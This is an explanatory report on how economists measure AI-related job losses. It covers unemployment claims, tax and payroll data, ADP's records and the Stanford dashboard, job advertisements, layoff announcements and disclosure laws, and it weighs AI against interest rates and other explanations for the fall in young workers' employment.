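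Every quarter, employers covered by unemployment insurance report to their state how many people they employed each month and the total wages they paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines these reports into the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. Because the census covers nearly all employers, it has no sampling error and can provide figures for individual counties and detailed industries.

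The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages doesn't record occupations, so its employment count wouldn't change if a bank replaced 200 clerks with software and hired 200 engineers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also withholds figures that would reveal a single company's employment, so if a county's only large insurer cut 120 jobs, the loss might not appear in the published data.

The census is published after about five months and is the main basis of the yearly benchmark revision. Employers pay unemployment insurance tax on each worker, so they have no reason to report workers who don't exist, but they do have a reason to leave people out, for example by calling employees contractors. If more employers did this, the count would be too low.

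Both claims and the quarterly count are harder to manipulate because each state collects its own data. To hide a national rise in layoffs, a president would need the cooperation of many state offices, some under governors from the other party, or would have to change the total after the states had reported. Outsiders could detect a changed total by adding up the state counts. Economists added them up during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when the Labor Department stopped its weekly national release but kept posting the state counts. They estimated the few missing states and applied seasonal factors the department had published in advance.

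A state could still distort its own figures. Florida and North Carolina limit benefits to 12 weeks when unemployment is low, so people there drop out of continuing claims sooner than in most states, whether or not they have found work. Such limits affect new claims less.

### Payroll-tax data in Britain and the Nordic countries

Britain gets much more information from the same kind of tax payment. An American tax deposit doesn't even give the number of workers, but since 2013 most British employers have had to send the tax authority details of each employee's pay on or before payday. The tax authority and the Office for National Statistics use these reports to publish a monthly count of employees, with median pay and breakdowns by age, industry and region. The first estimate comes out two or three weeks after the month ends, so a hiring freeze could show up within weeks as a fall in the number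 of under-25s on payrolls.

In Britain, too, faster estimates are less accurate. The first estimate uses about 85% of the information, and statisticians fill in the rest. For May 2025 it showed a drop of 109,000 employees, which they revised a month later to about 25,000. The count also excludes self-employed people, and it doesn't show whether someone who leaves a payroll is looking for work. Still, the count gave Britain a usable measure of employment when its household survey failed.

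The Nordic countries go further by linking records through personal identity numbers. Norwegian employers send one monthly report that serves the tax authority, the welfare agency and the statistical office. It includes each worker's occupation and contracted hours. Danish employers report each employee's pay every month, and Statistics Denmark publishes employment figures about seven weeks after the month ends.

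Denmark's registers can reveal people who were never hired. A researcher can use the tax register to find the share of 2026 graduates with no wages and compare it with earlier years. Some of those graduates will have emigrated or returned to study, but other registers record both. American unemployment claims and tax deposits contain no comparable information.

Denmark's system has the disadvantage that a few national offices hold all the records. Danish workers can check their own records online, but nobody outside those offices can recalculate the national totals. The American system is slower and less detailed, but it is harder for one government to control because it is divided among 50 states.

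### What a government could still do

A government that couldn't falsify tax receipts could still stop publishing the daily figures. The Daily Treasury Statement is a financial report, so the 1985 rules on the release dates of economic statistics don't protect it, and the Treasury, which publishes it, is run by a political appointee. Combining withheld taxes with other taxes in a single line would attract less attention than ending the statement. The Treasury renamed or split several other lines in January 2021 in an ordinary modernization, and it could describe this change the same way.

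Investors who lend to the government use the Treasury's daily statement and would probably object if it disappeared. The Treasury also needs to track its cash whatever happens to the statistical agencies. During the 2025 shutdown, when interviewers missed a month of the household survey, the Congressional Budget Office could still use the daily statements to estimate receipts. If the Treasury stopped publishing them, analysts would still have California's withholding data, which the state reports every weekday, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. But California doesn't represent the country well because its receipts depend so much on technology shares.

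A government could legally distort tax receipts by changing tax rules, and the change would be easy to defend. In 1992, an election year, President George H.W. Bush lowered withholding without changing the tax people owed, so they received about $25 billion in their paychecks instead of later as refunds. He wanted to encourage spending, but the change also made withheld taxes harder to compare with the year before. Analysts can estimate the effect of such a change, though not exactly. An error of one percentage point would equal the tax from 3.3 million workers earning $50,000 each, so a tax cut during an automation shock could make receipts nearly useless as a measure of job losses for about a year.

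The federal government can also press states to withhold their claims figures. The New York Times reported that in March 2020, as claims surged, the Labor Department asked state officials to describe them only in general terms, such as "very high", until the national figures came out. The department was worried about the early release of numbers that move financial markets. The same request could be used to hide bad news, but it would have to reach every state, and in 2020 the email leaked almost immediately.

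Restricting access to detailed records would be harder for the public to notice. The government could keep publishing the national totals while researchers lost the linked wage records that show what happens to people after they leave a job. States own the original records and could share them directly, but a researcher would need separate agreements with dozens of agencies. The federal government also pays most of the cost of running state unemployment insurance offices, so a budget cut could delay the claims count and the quarterly census without an order to suppress either.

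## Private payroll data, job advertisements and layoff announcements

American tax deposits and unemployment claims don't show whether the people losing work had jobs that AI can do. Private companies that run payrolls, collect job advertisements or count layoff announcements often have some of that detail within weeks, and the president doesn't appoint their managers. But a company can stop sharing its data at any time, and the best private job figures depend on official statistics.

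### ADP's payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for more than 500,000 American employers with over 26 million workers, about one in five in the private sector. In *How representative is ADP employment data?*, Erik Brynjolfsson explains how the company turns these records into its monthly National Employment Report. He directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which helped ADP redesign the report in 2022, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

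ADP counts the people on its clients' payrolls in the week that includes the 12th of the month, as the official payroll survey does. The clients are a convenience sample, made up of employers that chose ADP rather than employers selected to represent the country. They tend to be larger than other employers, and manufacturers and employers in the Northeast are overrepresented. To correct for this, ADP groups its clients by industry, state and size, then weights each group to match its share in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, the near-complete official count from state tax records.

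The weights can change the result a lot. Employers with fewer than 50 people have 32.4% of the workers in ADP's records but 43.9% of those in the census. Suppose these small employers cut 1% of their jobs while larger ones add 1%. Employment would grow by 0.35% in ADP's raw records but by 0.12% after weighting. Across roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, the difference is about 310,000.

Weighting can't correct for differences between employers of the same size in the same industry and state. Companies that outsource their payroll are likely to be more profitable than other companies, and ADP's clients tend to grow faster than other employers. ADP therefore adjusts its clients' growth to match the census, but the census comes out about five months late. If ADP's clients adopt AI sooner than other companies, its figures could exaggerate national job losses until newer census data arrives.

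The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* compares ADP's estimates of private employment with the official figures from 2022 to 2025. ADP's estimates of monthly job growth were only about 4% too low on average, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. They were within 25% of the official figure in fewer than half the months, and within 10% in only one month out of six.

Percentages exaggerate ADP's error when employment barely changes. For October 2025, the official figures showed a gain of 1,000 jobs and ADP showed a gain of 47,000, but the gap of 46,000 is much smaller than the change the payroll survey can reliably detect. The gap for October 2024 is harder to dismiss, because the official figures showed a loss of 1,000 jobs and ADP showed a gain of 221,000.

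ADP's largest error was in April 2020, when it estimated a loss of 6.1 million private-sector jobs, compared with the official figure of 19.6 million. ADP's report mainly counts people listed on a payroll, whether or not they were paid, and many employers kept unpaid staff on their books during the pandemic. This probably explains much of the gap. The problem should matter less for AI displacement, because an employer that has permanently replaced a worker has no reason to keep her on the payroll.

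ADP's figures can still be useful before the official ones are final. Revisions lowered the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of job growth for the first half of 2025 by about 488,000, to within 14,000 of ADP's total. ADP's revisions over those months totaled only 2,000 jobs. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) summarizes a paper that found that data from ADP, the investment company Vanguard and the JPMorganChase Institute helped predict both the first and third official estimates of job growth.

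ADP also publishes a national estimate three times a month, with a two-week delay. Each estimate averages the last four weekly changes in employment. Richardson and Decker (2026) explain in *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* that ADP doesn't break this estimate down by industry or region because the most recent weeks are too erratic. ADP's fastest figure therefore can't show which kinds of work are disappearing.

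### Stanford's fixed sample

Economists can track employment by occupation with the monthly dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab builds from ADP's records. It follows 25,000 firms, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million people whose occupation the researchers could identify, less than a fifth of the workers ADP pays.

The researchers leave out firms without five full years of ADP records because a company that switched to another payroll provider would otherwise look as if it had laid off its entire staff. But this rule hides some real job losses. Suppose ten translation agencies each employ 20 translators, and AI puts two agencies out of business. If the other eight keep all their staff, the dashboard shows no change, although a fifth of the translators have lost their jobs. The five-year window moves forward every month, so the two closed agencies also drop out of the figures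 for earlier months.

The dashboard can also overstate job losses among young people. If graduates who would once have joined an established bank now join startups, it records the bank's reduced hiring but not the startups' new jobs. The fall it shows in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations therefore applies only to established firms that stayed with ADP.

Some groups within the sample of 4.6 million workers are also small. The researchers rank occupations by AI exposure and divide them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations. The least exposed group contains only 6.4% of the workers, and people aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of the whole sample. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, the least exposed group has about 22,000 of them and the most exposed has about 130,000. A few large employers could noticeably affect the figures for the smaller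 group.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to expand and reweight the sample. Reweighting would make the sample more representative of existing employers, but it would still exclude new and closed firms unless the lab also dropped the five-year rule.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements respond sooner than payroll data, and they also describe the work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that employers' advertisements for junior jobs increasingly omit tasks that generative AI can do. No official American series would show this change.

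The job site Indeed publishes an index of the number of ads on its site. Lightcast and Revelio Labs, which sell labor market data, gather ads from many sites, so they have to remove duplicates. An employer may post a vacancy on its own website and on two job boards, and a recruitment agency may advertise it again without naming the employer. Software can compare job titles, locations and wording, but matching that is too strict leaves duplicates in, and matching that is too loose merges separate vacancies. LinkUp avoids most duplicates by collecting ads only from employers' own websites, but this gives large employers too much weight.

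The official survey of job openings, JOLTS, counts positions instead of ads. An opening must be a real job that could start within 30 days, and the employer must be recruiting for it outside the workplace. Suppose an insurer advertises ten claims handler jobs in one ad, which four other sites copy. A raw count of ads would be five, a count with duplicates removed would be one, and JOLTS would record ten openings if it sampled the insurer. If the insurer then buys an AI system and decides to hire only two people, but the ads stay up, its openings in JOLTS fall to two and both ad counts stay the same.

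Many ads are for jobs that employers don't intend to fill soon, if ever. A company may want a supply of résumés or to look as if it is growing. These ads have little effect on the trend if their share of the total is constant, but a rising share makes a fall in genuine ads look smaller. Suppose 800 of 1,000 ads are genuine and employers withdraw a quarter of the genuine ones. If the 200 ads that aren't genuine stay up, the total falls by only 20%. If employers also post 100 more ads for jobs they don't mean to fill, it falls by 10%.

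Job ads and official counts of job openings moved together in the largest recent swings. Both were more than 50% above their pre-pandemic level in early 2022, and both had fallen close to it by mid-2025. This doesn't show why hiring slowed. Pawel Adrjan of Indeed says in UNLEASH's *Economists urge HR leaders to watch the signals, not the headlines* (2026) that a fall in postings may be cyclical. He thinks that changes in job design and in the skills employers want can last longer.

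### Online profiles

Revelio also uses online professional profiles, where people list their employers and job titles. A profile can show that a laid-off claims handler became a teacher, which payroll records from her old company can't. But people tend to report a new job sooner than the loss of an old one. If the handler leaves her old job on her profile until she finds another, she looks employed the whole time she is out of work. Profiles also cover office workers better than cleaners or builders. This makes national totals harder to estimate, but it matters less for measuring AI displacement, since office jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

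The Richmond Fed's comparison shows how closely three private estimates of monthly job growth matched the official one between 2022 and 2025.

| | ADP | Revelio | LinkUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Payroll records | Online job data | Employers' websites |
| Correlation with official job growth | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Months in which both showed a gain or both a loss | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Average ratio to official job growth | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.45 |

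Employment grew in most of these months, so an estimate that always showed a gain would have scored well in the third row without detecting any job losses.

### Layoff announcements

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 75,321 for November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of those cuts, almost 17 times October's 1,265 (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

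| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |

More than half of the fall in total announced job cuts came from government. Blumenfeld reports that government agencies announced 23,794 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 92% fewer than a year earlier. That decline doesn't show whether AI is displacing people at private companies.

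The AI figures vary widely from month to month. Employers attributed about 8,700 cuts to AI in August, September and October combined, and more than twice as many in November alone. A single company can cause such a jump. In November, the consumer products company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had more cuts than any other state. Much of November's increase may therefore come from one plan that will take years to carry out.

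The increase among insurers is more relevant to AI because they do much of their work in offices. They announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions. Still, announcements cover few of the country's layoffs. The announced cuts attributed to AI in November equaled about 1% of the 1.8 million layoffs and dismissals in December 2025.

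Layoff announcements can give early warning because they come before people leave, but they miss hiring freezes. Some announced cuts never happen, and others happen through voluntary departures.

### Why employers may name the wrong cause

Challenger counts the reasons employers give for job cuts and doesn't check them. A company that attributes cuts to AI rather than to falling sales suggests to investors that it will produce as much at lower cost, which gives them less reason to sell its shares. Companies that have spent heavily on AI have a further reason to credit it with savings, and those that sell AI can use their own layoffs to advertise it.

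Employers also have reasons not to mention AI when they announce layoffs. Doing so can anger customers, unions and politicians, and may make the remaining staff less willing to help automate their own work. A manager may also not know the cause. If an insurer loses customers, buys an AI system and dismisses 120 claims handlers in the same year, nobody can say exactly how many of them it would have kept without the AI system.

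The number of jobs lost to AI could therefore be higher or lower than the number of cuts attributed to it. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labor data don't show AI replacing workers en masse. That is evidence against very large losses, though smaller ones could still go undetected.

Job ads offer a partial check on a company's explanation for layoffs. If an insurer says AI has replaced its claims handlers but advertises six months later for similar staff in a country where wages are lower, AI was probably not the main reason.

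### Mass-layoff notices and New York's question

The legal notices required before mass layoffs are harder for a company to use as publicity. They give the employer's name and the number of people affected, and they go to workers or their unions as well as to the state. If officials left a notice off a public website, many people would already know about the layoffs.

The federal law generally requires notice only when an employer with at least 100 workers lays off at least 50 people at one site. An insurer that dismissed 40 people at each of ten offices could cut 400 jobs without filing a federal notice.

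In March 2025 New York began asking employers on its layoff notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in just over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

If automation had contributed to the layoffs at one in 50 of these companies and all of them had answered truthfully, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box would be about 4% (0.98^160). So either automation played a part at very few of them or some employers gave wrong answers. The second seems likely, given how often companies cite AI in public.

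Employers may also disagree about what the question means. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), says that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

### Disclosure laws and bills

Several states and members of Congress want employers to report more.

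| Law or bill | Status | What employers report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed to a mass layoff |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technological change |
| California's SB 951 | Takes effect in July 2027 | Whether AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff |
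| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in 2026; unsigned in late August | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, and positions left unfilled |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both houses | AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining |
| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Introduced in the Senate | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |

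These measures use different tests. AI could be "a factor" in a layoff that would have happened anyway, but the test in California's law is whether technology caused the layoff. If two states use different wording, one may have a higher count only because of its wording. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked senators in July to set common definitions, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

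California's governor signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. The law requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement, Giella reports. But the law keeps the existing thresholds for a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so it won't cover small layoffs or hiring freezes.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover hiring freezes. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says that publicly traded corporations, and businesses with more than 50 employees, would have to report positions they chose not to refill because of AI. They would report only once a year, which is too slow for an early warning, and would still decide for themselves which job losses to attribute to AI.

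The federal Clarity Act has support from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) went to committee in November 2025, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) followed in June. According to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), it would initially apply to publicly traded companies and federal agencies. The Department of Labor would collect and publish their reports through the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The numbers would come from employers with reasons to misreport them and pass through an understaffed agency under political pressure.

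The PREPARE Act would also add questions about AI to federal surveys. Both federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### ADP and the Federal Reserve

A private company can stop sharing its data without giving a reason. From at least 2018, ADP gave the Federal Reserve weekly data on about a fifth of private-sector workers, with a lag of only a week, according to a letter to ADP from Senator Warren (2025). On 28 August 2025, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller mentioned the data in a speech arguing for lower interest rates. ADP stopped supplying the data some time after the speech.

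Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) confirmed that ADP had suspended the arrangement and suggested that someone at ADP feared for its client relationships. Sources quoted in GlobeSt's *Fed Loses Key Employment Data as ADP Ends Access* (2025) said that ADP was displeased because Waller had confirmed the arrangement. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Fed chair Jerome Powell had already described the data in a 2019 public speech. ADP's chief economist declined to explain the suspension, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*.

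There is no public evidence that the White House was involved in ADP's decision. But the decision left the Federal Reserve without ADP's detailed data during the autumn government shutdown, when official job figures were also missing. Warren wrote that Powell had reportedly asked ADP to reverse it. On 28 October ADP began publishing its weekly national estimate, which gave the public a headline number but not the detailed data behind it that the Federal Reserve had lost. There is no public report that ADP has restored the Federal Reserve's access.

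### Pressure and commercial interests

Politicians have less formal power over private companies than over statistical agencies, but they can still punish companies for publishing unwelcome figures. Argentina fined economists who published their own inflation estimates. In August 2025 Trump publicly urged the head of Goldman Sachs to get a new economist after the bank estimated that consumers would bear most of the cost of his tariffs. An American company that published alarming job figures might worry about government contracts, regulators or a public attack by the president. It could stop publishing the figures and say that they no longer made money.

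Ordinary business interests can also affect what a company publishes. ADP earns its money from employers, who may not want outsiders to study their payrolls, and it sells them software with AI features. Indeed sells job advertising. Challenger sells help to companies that are laying people off, and its monthly count brings it free publicity. None of this shows that their figures are biased, but outsiders usually can't check, because the underlying records are private. Challenger's total is an exception, because people could recount many of the announcements, although they might disagree with how the firm classified the reasons.

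Private companies can also change their methods without the advance notice that federal agencies must give. In January 2026 ADP recalculated its whole published history and began correcting its clients' growth every quarter instead of once a year. The quarterly correction is probably an improvement, but ADP didn't explain the changes until a week after publishing the new figures. Until then, someone comparing them with saved copies of the old figures would have found differences without knowing why.

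### Private figures that depend on official ones

ADP needs the official census to decide how much weight to give each group of employers. Richardson and Decker report that the March 2025 census had more missing or redacted values than usual in its breakdowns by employer size, industry and location. ADP had to sort its clients into broader groups, which made its weighting less precise. Budget cuts that created more such gaps would damage both the official figures and ADP's, which are the best private alternative.

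Before 2022, ADP's public report was a forecast of the official job figure, based on ADP's own data and other public information (Federal Reserve, 2019). A match between the two was therefore only weak confirmation that the official number was right. For this reason, Federal Reserve economists worked with ADP's underlying records. *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources* argues that combining a series built from those records with the official survey reduces the errors in both.

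ADP's current report is more independent, but not entirely. If someone kept adding imaginary jobs to the official payroll survey, ADP's figures wouldn't follow, and the gap would grow every month. But ADP adjusts its figures to match the employment census, so inflating the census would inflate both series. Falsifying the census would be much harder, because employers file the original records with the states.

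ADP could still count its own clients' staff if the government stopped publishing the census. It could detect a 5% fall in the number of claims handlers at the same few thousand companies without official weights. But it couldn't reliably estimate how many claims handlers had lost their jobs nationally, and its correction for its clients' faster growth would become more outdated every month.

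## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Payroll records can show that employers are hiring fewer young claims handlers, but they don't show why. High interest rates, remote work and a weak economy can also reduce hiring. To isolate AI's effect, economists compare occupations where AI could do much of the work with those where it could do little.

### The standard comparison

Researchers start by giving each occupation an AI exposure score. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes the most widely used scores, which Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023. Eloundou's team took the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a Labor Department database, and had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the language model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software,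 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a claims handler spends 40% of her time writing letters and summarizing documents (1), 30% processing claims in the insurer's own system (0.5), and 30% visiting damaged homes (0). Her occupation's score is:

0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.55

Researchers then rank the occupations and divide them into groups, often five. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. The usual starting date is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers measure how employment in each group has changed since then and subtract one change from the other:

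estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers (exposed) | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Stock clerks (less exposed) | 1,000 | 970 | −3% |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −7 points |

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without AI, both occupations would have shrunk by 3%. If a downturn normally reduces the number of claims handlers by twice the percentage it reduces the number of stock clerks, the downturn caused 6 points of the handlers' 10% fall and AI caused only 4.

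The comparison can also exaggerate displacement when displaced workers move into the comparison occupation. If 50 of the displaced handlers become stock clerks, there are 1,020 clerks instead of 970. The estimated effect then grows from −7 to −12 percentage points, even though AI has displaced nobody else.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

The 0.5 in the scoring is a judgment about how much credit to give software that firms have yet to build or connect. The claims handler's score would be 0.40 with no credit and 0.70 with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues rescored every task with seven newer AI models. They counted more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 study depending on this choice, which they say no data can settle.

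The original scores are also out of date. They reflect GPT-4's ratings from 2023, but economists still use them in 2026, when AI systems can operate browsers and office software.

The tasks within a job can also change, and a fixed exposure score doesn't reflect this. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored the AI exposure of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the average ad described work that was less exposed. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and 39.5% from employers changing the tasks within similar jobs. The rest came from the two changes happening together. If insurers now hire claims handlers mainly to visit damaged homes, the job's fixed score would still be high.

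Other scores use records of how people use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic built one from conversations with the company's Claude models. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude's work-related traffic contains at least 100 examples of it. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half.

Scores based on what AI could do in theory differ greatly from scores based on its recorded use. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude's recorded use covers only 33%. About 30% of American workers have a recorded-use score of zero.

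Anthropic calls potential and recorded use "highly correlated" because 97% of the tasks people bring to Claude are tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated feasible. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab report little correlation between exposure and Claude use. Both can be right, because people rarely use Claude for tasks it can't do but also don't use it for many tasks it can. An occupation can therefore score high on potential and low on use.

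Recorded use of AI is closer to what an employer might act on, but it shows only that somebody used AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) points out that a worker who tried it may not have come to rely on it.

### Who controls the usage data

AI developers hold the records of how people use their systems and decide what to publish. Anthropic has released data on how Claude is used for individual tasks, including separate figures for business customers. OpenAI has released less detail. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the public data on ChatGPT in 2025 cover 41 broad work activities, compared with 17,659 tasks for Claude. The Budget Lab's researchers have asked all the leading developers to publish more.

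Outsiders can't check these figures because the conversations are private. A developer could also stop publishing them, as ADP stopped sending data to the Federal Reserve. Developers also have an interest in the results, since evidence of heavy use helps sell their products and evidence of job losses may invite regulation.

Even unmanipulated usage data cover only one company's customers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, about nine times their 3.4% share of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

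Yin and Ogut estimated how employment had changed since 2022 in occupations with more recorded AI use, and repeated the analysis with different sources of usage data. In the earliest data on Claude's consumer users, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. In the latest consumer data, the fall was 0.22 points. The employment figures and method were identical, so only the mix of conversations had changed. When they used data on Claude's business customers instead, more AI use was associated with a rise in employment.

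They then reweighted the data to match the mix of occupations in the American workforce. The estimate from Claude data shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate from Microsoft Copilot data, whose users are more like the workforce, shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. The correction doesn't account for differences within an occupation, such as any difference in tasks between programmers who use Claude and those who don't.

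### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of ADP payroll records that they revised in August 2026. They found no widespread job loss across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it had grown about 10% in the other three. The exposed group is therefore at 89% of its starting level and the others are at 110%:

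0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = −19%

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving.

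The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the same method to track these trends monthly on its dashboard. The table shows annual employment growth since November 2022, as reported by the lab in August 2026.

| | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |

Employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and customer service representatives, but has grown among young home health aides. The dashboard also uses Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment has fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where handing tasks over is common, while working with AI has no clear relationship with employment. This pattern would be expected if AI were displacing people, but it relies on usage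 data with the problems described above.

The figures by gender are harder to explain by AI alone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added them to the dashboard, and the October 2026 version gives these growth rates for workers aged 22 to 25.

| | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | −5.8 points |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | −1.8 points |
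| Men, per year since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | −5.2 points |
| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | −4.2 points |

Over the past year, young women lost jobs almost as fast in the occupations least exposed to AI as in more exposed ones, so something other than AI probably explains much of the recent decline in their employment. But the least exposed group is small, and a few large employers could have caused its job losses.

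### Other explanations for the decline

ChatGPT appeared while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, which reduces hiring. Iscenko and Millet, in a study described by Brookings, found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began falling faster than in other occupations in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think higher interest rates fit that timing better than ChatGPT does. Frank and colleagues reached similar results.

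Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. They concede that their interest-rate data cover broad occupations and don't separate young workers from older ones. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Tucker found a 12.4% relative decline among 22- to 24-year-olds in government records and attributes up to a quarter of it to interest rates.

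The critics are partly right about timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a stricter comparison that accounts for changes in each firm's total hiring, so if a bank stops hiring everyone, it doesn't attribute the missing young analysts to AI. In this comparison, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. A 2024 start is more plausible because few firms could have reorganized their work around AI within months of ChatGPT's release.

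But the stricter estimates have since become less reliable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen improved their data processing and found that these estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on the exact statistical method (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, August 2026).

Remote work is another possible cause, since AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Managers may hesitate to hire beginners who would have no colleagues working beside them. Lambert and Schindler find that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after adjusting for remote work, and also after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. The two groups used different data, and neither result is conclusive.

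Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation because exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that weakens demand for graduates looks like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in the education, health care and public administration sectors.

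Recessions show that the pattern can appear without AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used records that employers file with the states to add a further subtraction:

relative change for the young = (exposed − other, young workers) − (exposed − other, older workers)

This removes any shock that affects exposed industries equally at all ages. They calculated it with logarithms, which convert to the percentages below.

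| Period | Relative change for young workers in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −18% |
| 2022–2025 | −16% |

Employers also cut back on young workers in AI-exposed industries in the 2001 and 2008 recessions, before AI chatbots existed, so AI is evidently not the only possible cause. But those industries also lost older workers in both recessions, which they have not clearly done recently. The recent decline in young workers is also larger than in most periods without a downturn, and there has been no official recession since 2020. The comparison makes AI less necessary to explain the recent decline, but it can't rule AI out.

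Meng and Chen also checked the household survey for the decline. They found a relative fall of 12%, even though the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed. Combining occupations and states differently reduced the fall to 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

St. Louis Fed economists have come to different conclusions. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes young people's difficulties to the "low-hire, low-fire" economy, since people looking for a first job depend on new vacancies. But *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district to demand for AI-related jobs.

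The decline in employment is concentrated among young workers in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. No rival explanation easily accounts for this whole pattern, and interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce it. But several causes could each explain part of the decline, and nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

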